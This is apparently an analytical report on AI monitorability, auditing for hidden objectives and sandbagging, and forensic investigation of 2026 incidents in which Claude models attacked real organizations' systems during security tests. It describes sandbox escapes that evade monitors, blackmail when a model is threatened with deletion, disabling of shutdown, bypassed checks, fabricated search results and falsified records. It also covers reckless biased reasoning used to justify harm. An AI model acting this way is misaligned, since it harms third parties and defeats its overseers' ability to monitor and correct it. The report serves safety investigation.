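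AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May, AISI warned that monitorability could decline. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues now report for AISI, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

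One factor is a model's need to write its reasoning down, as the result for GPT-6 Astra shows. Another is its inability to control what that reasoning contains. Recent models are better at leaving out specified content, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models do it unasked.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a model can do) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release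 version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers commonly rely on one advanced model to read another's actions and reasoning. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The post argues that OpenAI has no promising backup for chain-of-thought monitoring, although the company is investing more in other methods. Models may get better at unwritten reasoning as they become more capable, in which case developers can't easily avoid the problem while they keep building stronger ones.

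Interpretability cannot yet replace other ways of evaluating models. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later training of Mythos 5, but used them to select transcripts for closer study by Claude and, in the most worrying cases, by people. Anthropic does not treat the verbalizer's descriptions as a reliable account of the model's thinking.

### Tests of the auditors

AI researchers have begun to check auditors against a known answer, as was done at Halden. They train a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask auditors who have not been told about the flaw to find it.

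Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting their flaws. They invented 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Four teams then investigated the model. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its internals or training data, failed.

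This result is encouraging about what well-equipped auditors can do, but it comes from only four teams and one model. The teams that succeeded had several advantages, so the result does not show how much interpretability contributed by itself. An exercise like this also gives auditors good reason to expect a flaw. Because the only model they examined was flawed, the exercise could not test whether they would raise a false alarm about a sound one.

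A later auditing game, which AISI published in December 2025, tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. One team prepared five models, only some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Sandbagging models imitated weaker ones well enough to defeat tests based on behaviour alone. A little extra training on the task brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement was not proof of sandbagging.

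*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret loyalties. The models deny these behaviours when asked. An AI agent ran the audits with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent succeed. The agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts for the models, not with those that read the models' internals. As with the drain tank gauges at Three Mile Island, the information was available but the investigator did not use it well.

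Researchers deliberately added all these flaws to otherwise ordinary models. A disposition that develops on its own during training might be easier to find because nobody has tried to hide it, or harder because no set of documents in the training data describes it.

### Investigating an alarming action

Model forensics is the study of why a model did something alarming. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by the researchers behind a 2026 paper on the subject, calls an AI system misaligned if it knew that an action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and mistaken if it caused harm without realizing it. If a confused model deleted code that monitored its actions, a filter that requires a person to approve deletions may be enough. A model that meant to escape oversight will look for a way around the filter.

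The researchers list ten alarming behaviours for which closer study produced benign explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results to leave out damaging claims about Anthropic, apparently because it took the claims for a malicious attempt to manipulate it. Some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86% of runs when threatened with deletion. The rate dropped to 18% after Hopman and colleagues removed a sentence telling it to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals.

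Unlike at Three Mile Island, the investigators can run the same incident hundreds of times, changing one detail of the prompt each time. They can also use resampling, restarting the model from a chosen point in the transcript, to find out which parts of the context matter. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed someone, so the most incriminating sentences in a chain of thought may not be the ones that cause the action.

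In one case from the paper, researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, a simple coding task that required it to install an automatic check and then save its work. The existing code was full of errors that the check would reject. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks about how much work the fixes would be.

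The researchers tested predictions from each explanation. If the model was avoiding work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes advise someone else in the same position to leave the errors alone, and it never did. If it was misaligned and wanted to hide what it had done, it should choose a narrower review of its work after cheating than after doing the job properly, but it showed no such preference. The researchers concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that the last test could have failed for other reasons, such as the model recognizing it as a test or not understanding it.

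This is better practice than matching a behaviour to the first explanation that fits, because each experiment compares what two explanations predict. The list of ten is weaker evidence of how often alarming behaviour will turn out to be benign, because the researchers compiled it to show that benign explanations are common. Some of the explanations are also only partly reassuring. Blackmail in 18% of runs is still a high rate. The researchers attribute another item on the list, Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions, to an excessive drive to finish the user's task. But Anthropic found features in several of those transcripts suggesting that the model represented its actions as unsafe or against the rules. If the model knew that the user would object, its actions would count as misalignment under the researchers' own definition, even if it was trying to help.

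When earlier warning signs have had benign explanations, people can also accept the next benign explanation too easily. At Three Mile Island, a leak had kept the discharge pipe hot for weeks, so the crew had a ready explanation for a hot pipe. The forensics researchers similarly think people are right to be sceptical of alarming claims about AI, but expect that convincing anyone of a true case will take a great deal of evidence, especially if a capable model misbehaves only where an innocent explanation is available.

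Forensics depends on being able to repeat the incident. Developers need at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even that may not be enough if the model interacted with live internet services, because investigators cannot restore those services to their earlier state. They may have to simulate the services' responses with another language model.

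## The Claude incidents of 2026: a diagnosis made and revised

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to work out why several of its models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. It published one diagnosis on July 30 and a much less reassuring one on September 9. In between, it learned a good deal about how far to trust the models' explanations, but little more about what the models had done.

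### Seven runs on the open internet

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own security tests and described the three incidents it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it discovered a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

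All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice target to retrieve hidden data. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access. But Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, had misconfigured them and left the connection open, and neither company knew. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

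Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, for its fictional target to install. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI took it down, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's live database. In four other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name and copied and altered the real company's users' records.

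An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its practice target when the test software shut the target down after 24 hours. The model searched for the target and broke into an unrelated organization's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. It later broke into a third party's machine, and over the whole run it tried to give up seven more times.

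In a separate incident, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain this incident.

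### The July diagnosis

On July 30, Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. The prompts had included a statement that there was no internet access, and the models regularly described what they found as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems believing these were part of the exercise. It called the belief arguably reasonable, since such exercises often include realistic details.

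This diagnosis was partly correct. The misconfiguration explained how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on for hours once there. Some of the crews that Roth and colleagues filmed had likewise settled on a real cause that was only part of the explanation.

The July report also contained evidence against its own conclusion. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. Anthropic remarked that a human participant who had to go to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise.

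The internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it identified its target as unrelated to the exercise, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better.

By August 31, Anthropic no longer regarded the incidents as operational failures alone. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but did not settle whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real.

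In the full assessment of September 9, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed," and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. This was a good reason to publish early, but Anthropic could have described the models' statements in the July report without treating them as beliefs.

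### Stated belief and the valve light

The models took real systems for simulated ones or assumed they had permission to attack. Anthropic's staff wrongly attributed this behavior to an honest mistake rather than a disposition to press on regardless. They could have recognized that the models were mistaken and still asked whether the mistake was honest, but they used the models' descriptions of their surroundings as evidence of the models' motives. An automated monitor made the same error with Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

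The Three Mile Island crew took an indicator light as proof that the valve had shut, but the light followed only the control signal. Anthropic similarly read "this is a simulation" in a transcript and concluded that the model believed it. Mythos 5 may have been honestly mistaken, or it may have been set on finishing the task and adopted whatever view of its surroundings allowed it to continue. In either case, it would probably write that it was in a simulation. If, hypothetically, it would do so in 95% of the relevant passages in the first case and 90% in the second, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06 in favor of an honest mistake. Hundreds of such passages add little, because they all come from one source.

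The comparison has limits. Unlike the valve light, which had no effect on the valve, a model's written reasoning can affect what it does next. When Anthropic began the internal research model's reasoning with a statement that its target was real, the model backed off in every re-run. Anthropic also had less excuse than the crew, because it had a week instead of two hours and had already documented in its system cards that models do not always write down what they are thinking.

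The crew at Three Mile Island could have checked the light by closing the block valve. Anthropic did make a similar check before publishing the September assessment, re-running the models with different evidence to test their statements.

### What Mythos 5 was able to recognize

If Mythos 5 could not tell the real internet from a simulation, its mistake might have been innocent. Anthropic therefore showed the output of each action in the run to a fresh instance of the model, without the preceding transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances said 79% of the outputs came from a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described only 1% as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

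This comparison somewhat overstates the bias. The fresh instances had not read that there was no internet access, and a model that had read this was right to demand more evidence. The fresh instances were also answering a direct question, whereas the 1% figure includes only what the model wrote unprompted. Even excluding the outputs on which it took no position, the model recognized a sign of reality only about 1 time in 73.

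A prior belief should also weaken as contrary evidence accumulates, and a run of 1,881 actions gave the model many chances to find such evidence. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each new sign was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would then make the odds about even, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024.

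Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation by supposing that the simulation was bigger. When it found many real internet domains, it called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment." When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. A perfect copy of the internet would produce the same outputs as the real one, so no output could count against the hypothesis that it was in such a copy. But a perfect copy was far less likely to begin with than the closed exercise that the prompt described. The model never took this into account, and never tested its surroundings systematically.

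Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later the share was 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package. The share fell after the test software first condensed the model's record of its earlier work, but rose to about 40% after the second time. The evidence pointed towards the real internet throughout, so something other than the evidence was influencing the answers.

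The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read: in 27% of its answers, compared with 13% for ordinary questions. Anthropic considers this effect fairly small, but it suggests that the model held back some doubts when it expected people to see them.

In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. Across similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time, and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Even a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, should have been enough to stop it, because harming real organizations is surely more than 19 times as bad as needlessly giving up on a test.

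### Changing the evidence

To test whether Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic restarted the model from two points in the transcript and edited the output preceding each. At the first point, the model was still exploring the systems it could reach, and at the second, it was about to commit to the upload. Some edits added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details, and others added signs that they were fake.

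At the second point, signs of reality increased how often the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of re-runs to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. At the first point, it took such actions in 74 to 89% of re-runs, whatever the evidence. In one re-run, the model noted that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation and wrote "proceeding regardless".

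This result is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. If the model had attacked only because it thought everything was fake, it should have attacked less often once it admitted that the systems might be real.

Anthropic then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never went through with the original upload, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. So the model did care whether its targets were real. It avoided harm when it was certain, but it gave little weight to harm that was merely likely, and it rarely interpreted its evidence as conclusive.

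A reminder to stay within the task also worked, but not for long. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it read before a harmful action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found it in the other two incidents it studied closely.

The edited outputs in these experiments cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment. Each re-run also starts partway through a transcript, so the model may partly be continuing what it finds there. But this is true of both the edited and unedited re-runs, so it does not easily explain the differences between them.

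### Readings from inside the model

Anthropic's interpretability readings were much less decisive. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. Anthropic used a verbalizer, which describes a model's activations in words. In 44 of these actions (19%), its output indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not. A second tool compares an activation with those that usually come before a given word. With it, Anthropic found traces of hedging words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text.

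The 19% is hard to judge without knowing how often the verbalizer would give such a description for a model that sincerely believed it was in a simulation. If that rate were 15%, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3. Some of the descriptions are also ambiguous. One, that a real payment page had loaded, might reflect how convincing the page looked rather than what the model thought about the whole environment.

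In 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the verbalizer repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these phrases may be benign descriptions of the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation and would probably have continued afterwards.

For the internal research model, Anthropic could compare answers in which the model continued its task with answers in which it stopped. In 225 of 300 answers, the model stated that it would not attack a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it continued anyway. The verbalizer gave a stable sign of rationalization in ten of the 210, and no reliable sign in the answers where the model stopped. However, if those were the remaining 15 of the 225, a sign that appears in 5% of answers would be absent from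 all 15 about half the time by chance.

Anthropic treats the readings as weak evidence, inconclusive by themselves, that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The September diagnosis does not depend on them, because the edited transcripts already support it.

### Two other ways to go wrong

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. It thought the company had probably made an arrangement with the organizers, yet on average it gave a 25% probability that the company was a bystander with no connection to the exercise. It raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. When Anthropic pressed it to name who had authorized the attack, it always conceded that nobody had, though such a pointed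 question invites that answer.

The internal research model did at least investigate, using about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. The evidence was somewhat mixed. Some security certificates were genuine, but some replies seemed to arrive too quickly to have travelled over a real network. Fresh instances judged 66% of the evidence to be a sign of a real system, while the model had judged only 31% that way during the run. In 75% of re-runs of this stage, it concluded that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later asked whether it had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time.

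The table shows how often each model went ahead with the attack when Anthropic re-ran it.

| Model and starting point | Change to the transcript | Re-runs that went ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | None | About 45% |
| | Signs that the systems were real | About 45% |
| | Outright statement that the host was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | 69% |
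| | Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| | Notice that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all only reading data |
| | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model, on recognizing a real company | None | 94.5% |
| | Fictional company name | 100% |
| | Reasoning begun with a statement that the target was real | 0% |

The rates can't be compared between models, because Anthropic counted different actions over different numbers of turns, but the kind of evidence that made each model stop is still informative. Opus 4.7 responded to a sign that it lacked permission, but not to more proof that the company was real, which it had already recognized. It had looked worst in the July report because it had attacked a company it recognized as real. In September, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, even though that model's written reasoning had seemed to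 offer a better excuse.

The encouraging detail from July, that the internal research model stopped when it did, also looks weaker. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs, so the timing may have been luck. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

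When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times. Anthropic has examined the incident involving that version in less depth but considers it the least worrying, although the model almost never considered that it might be attacking outsiders. Being unable to leave an impossible task seems to have contributed to both incidents.

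### Whether other models would have done the same

Putting other models in the same situation is one way to separate a model's disposition from its circumstances. Anthropic had nine models, including Mythos 5, take the next turn from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the upload. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of re-runs. Most of the others held back more than half the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always did.

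This suggests that the circumstances were not the only cause, but the results from the other transcripts were less clear. When Anthropic placed the models at the point where the internal research model began to attack its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while two older models held back about 85% of the time. These tests also covered only a single turn in a transcript that another model had written.

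Anthropic therefore built a simulated exercise with no solution inside its stated limits and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. This time they were right, so the result may not predict how they would behave on the real internet. The AI model running the exercise was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates.

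Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one during training will often be right. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation, and this became rarer as training went on. Anthropic also thinks that leaving some alignment exercises out of the model's training contributed.

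### What remains uncertain

Anthropic's revised diagnosis still does not suggest that a model was plotting against its developer. The company found no attempts to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. It also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Anthropic considers the behaviour seen in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It had already reported milder forms of both problems in system cards, and regards the incidents as more severe cases.

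The company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its own account. They relied heavily on AI models to classify the answers and could not check every classification. They say they still trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than re-runs or interpretability readings, because they have more experience with the first two. That preference is uncomfortable after July, but much of the new evidence comes from how statements and actions changed between conditions, which an investigator can use without taking any particular statement at face value.

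### Outside investigators

Anthropic was still investigating its own product, and it had reason to prefer some conclusions to others. It signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR would get transcripts from before and after the incidents and could interview employees, who had permission to share confidential information. The agreement was for an initial eight weeks and could be extended.

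METR had already carried out a similar investigation at OpenAI, described in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face attack. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files the models had exchanged. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

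The investigators concentrated on one week in July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its infrastructure, and the quality of its internal investigation. They had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that the models had falsified some of the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. The investigators acknowledged that, while drafting, they had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

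METR's access to Anthropic has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. In October, it gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

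METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research, stated its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so greater access did not let the public see more of the evidence.

As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the Claude incidents, so the September diagnosis still depends on Anthropic's own tests. Other researchers can check part of it because Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, but they would need the transcripts of the other incidents to check the rest.

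## Applying ATHEANA and CREAM to a decision to halt or retrain

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it trained two versions of the model and, by its own later account, chose the wrong one. Anthropic has published enough about what its staff knew at the time for an analyst to try ATHEANA and CREAM on that decision, although neither was designed for decisions of this kind.

### Two versions of Mythos 5

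During reinforcement learning, a model practises on many artificial tasks, which developers call environments. Anthropic had built a few to teach restraint. Its staff took an ordinary task, added a legitimate obstacle that made it impossible, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. They were unsure how good these environments were, because they had hardly any evidence that the training helped and some weak evidence that it made the model lazy.

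Anthropic trained the first version of Mythos 5, but not the second, on these environments. It also changed the second version's rewards to discourage unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse in the alignment evaluations, but the gap was no bigger than the variation Anthropic had seen between past training runs. The scores were still generally comparable to those of Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, and the two versions of Mythos 5 misbehaved in similar ways. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

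In September, Anthropic called removing the environments "a mistake stemming from imperfect information." It no longer blames them for the laziness and thinks their absence probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned compared with newer models.

Part of the evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more of these environments. It then tested the models in 12 simulated scenarios built to provoke biased reasoning, and another model graded the results from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the further-trained copy about 2.8.

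This supports Anthropic's change of mind, but not conclusively. The new branch had a broader set of environments than the few that Anthropic had left out, so the rejected version of Mythos 5 may have been only slightly better than the released one. Mythos 5 also looks less unusual in some tests. When Anthropic gave models coding tasks that tempted them to break out of a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Opus 5 and 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

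### From "very low" to "low"

The second decision concerned all of Anthropic's models. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later explained in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the change reflected greater uncertainty after the security-test incidents, but it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

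Anthropic therefore raised the rating before it changed its diagnosis. In mid-August it had not yet withdrawn its July view that the incidents were mainly operational failures. This order was sensible because the incidents had shown that the company could be badly surprised, which was a reason for less confidence whatever their cause.

The higher rating did not lead Anthropic to stop development or slow it broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. Its staff were already using the unreleased model heavily for coding and generating data.

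The wording of Anthropic's risk ratings had already been changing. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In April 2026, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models." In September, it kept the rating for Mythos 5.1 at "low", although that model was better at completing harmful side tasks unnoticed. In one test, Mythos 5.1 evaded the current monitor in 22% of attempts without written reasoning and 14% with it. Mythos Preview had evaded the weaker monitor in use at the time in 15% of attempts, both with and without written reasoning.

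METR had objected to some of the earlier reports. Its sharpest criticism concerned the risk from AI automating research and development, rather than the risk from misalignment. Anthropic had rated the automation risk as very low in February 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticizing the support for the rating, not claiming that the risk was high, much as a crew can be right that a valve is shut without having a good reason to think so.

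METR was milder about the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to publish something close to the second.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi reviewed the August report claim by claim. He agreed with the rating of "low" but found several of the arguments for it weak. He was especially doubtful that a model recognizing tests only partly undermines alignment assessments, and argued that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

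### The version choice as an ATHEANA analyst might see it

ATHEANA analysts begin by defining the failure. Here, the failure is that Anthropic releases a model that tends to act recklessly although a safer version is available. The unsafe act is choosing the second version over the safer one. Both Anthropic and the Three Mile Island crew gave up a protection to avoid its side effect. The crew cut back the injection pumps because they feared overfilling the circuit, and Anthropic removed a protective element from training because it feared a lazy model.

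In the base case, the evaluations work as intended. If the two versions differ substantially in alignment, their scores differ by far more than normal variation, and the staff keep the safer one. If the versions are equally safe, their scores are close, and the staff can pick the more usable one without giving up safety. Staff who follow an informal rule of ignoring gaps within normal variation therefore choose correctly in both cases.

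That rule is also the first weak point. Suppose that leaving out the environments really makes the average score one point worse, and that the scores of otherwise identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. The gap between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. At the usual 5% significance level, the staff would treat a gap as real only if it were at least about 2.8 points, which would happen about one time in ten. The other nine times, they would miss that the model had become worse. These numbers are invented, but the problem generally arises when a developer has only one training run of each version.

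A gap inside the normal range is still weak evidence of harm. With the same invented numbers, a gap of exactly one point is about 1.3 times as likely if the change did harm as if it made no difference. The staff's enthusiasm for the second version was a much stronger signal, but of usability. It may even have been a sign of worse alignment, because a model that rarely stops to ask a question or report that it can't finish a task is pleasant to work with but also more likely to continue when it should stop.

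The analyst next searches for deviations by varying the facts behind the decision until the staff's usual reasoning misleads them. A dangerous tendency might appear only in rare situations. Mythos 5 behaved worst in a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that both mixed these signs and had no permitted solution. The tendency might also develop slowly. Mythos 5 took well over a hundred actions to reason away its doubts, and Anthropic said in September that it was adapting its evaluations to include runs of thousands of turns.

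In another deviation, the overall score is accurate but leaves out the trait that matters. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until the incidents. When it later tested several models for this trait, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 out of 10 and Mythos Preview about 2.4. The released version was comparable to Mythos Preview in the evaluations Anthropic ran at the time, but apparently not in biased reasoning.

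The baseline can also be unreliable. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally trained against Mythos Preview's chain of thought in around 8% of training episodes. If this taught the model to write innocent-looking reasoning, any measure that relies on written reasoning would make Mythos Preview look better than it was. That would have made the baseline stricter for Mythos 5. But if Mythos 5 had learned the same habit, both scores would be too favorable and the comparison would be uninformative.

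Finally, Anthropic had both removed the restraint environments from the second version's training and added rewards that discouraged needless questions. Employees may have preferred that version entirely because of the new rewards. A third version with both the environments and the new rewards would have separated the two explanations, much as closing the block valve would have shown whether the relief valve was leaking. But it would have required more training, which is far more work than turning a switch.

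An analyst working in the spring of 2026 might have missed the security exercise with mixed signals, which is obvious mostly in hindsight. The other weak points were easier to foresee. Anyone who knew how the two versions differed could have noticed that there were two changes, and knowing the normal variation was enough to calculate how large a decline it might hide.

### Chances to recover

ATHEANA analysts also ask whether later information would have led people to correct the unsafe act in time. Anthropic had several chances to make such a correction. It runs the security exercises regularly before releases, so it may already have had the transcript in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems when it released the model. If so, the most important indication was available but nobody had looked at it, as with the drain tank gauges on the back of the panel.

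The correction eventually came from outside Anthropic, which began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out this timing in a follow-up letter to the company. The earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the one from January for about seven. The office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

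Anthropic has since tested whether safeguards would have stopped the models. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, though it built them after the incidents and knew what to look for. An older classifier, which blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. A safeguard like this can limit the damage from a bad choice of model, but it corrects the choice only if somebody notices the blocked actions and asks why there are so many.

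### A sum with invented numbers

No published human reliability analysis appears to cover a developer's decision to halt or retrain a model. Engineers have applied CREAM to steelmaking, chemical spills and aviation, but always to people who operate equipment. The August Risk Report comes closer in form because it resembles a probabilistic risk assessment. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic divides the risk into several kinds of misalignment, and for each multiplies the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. But the calculation has no separate term for a manager who chooses the wrong version or a team that leaves a transcript unread.

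ATHEANA's formula can supply such an entry. Every number in the following table is invented. The calculation assumes the model is misaligned. The failure is that the developer continues with it and does not correct that decision in time.

| Signals from a misaligned model | P(signals) | P(developer carries on) | P(no correction) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.060 |
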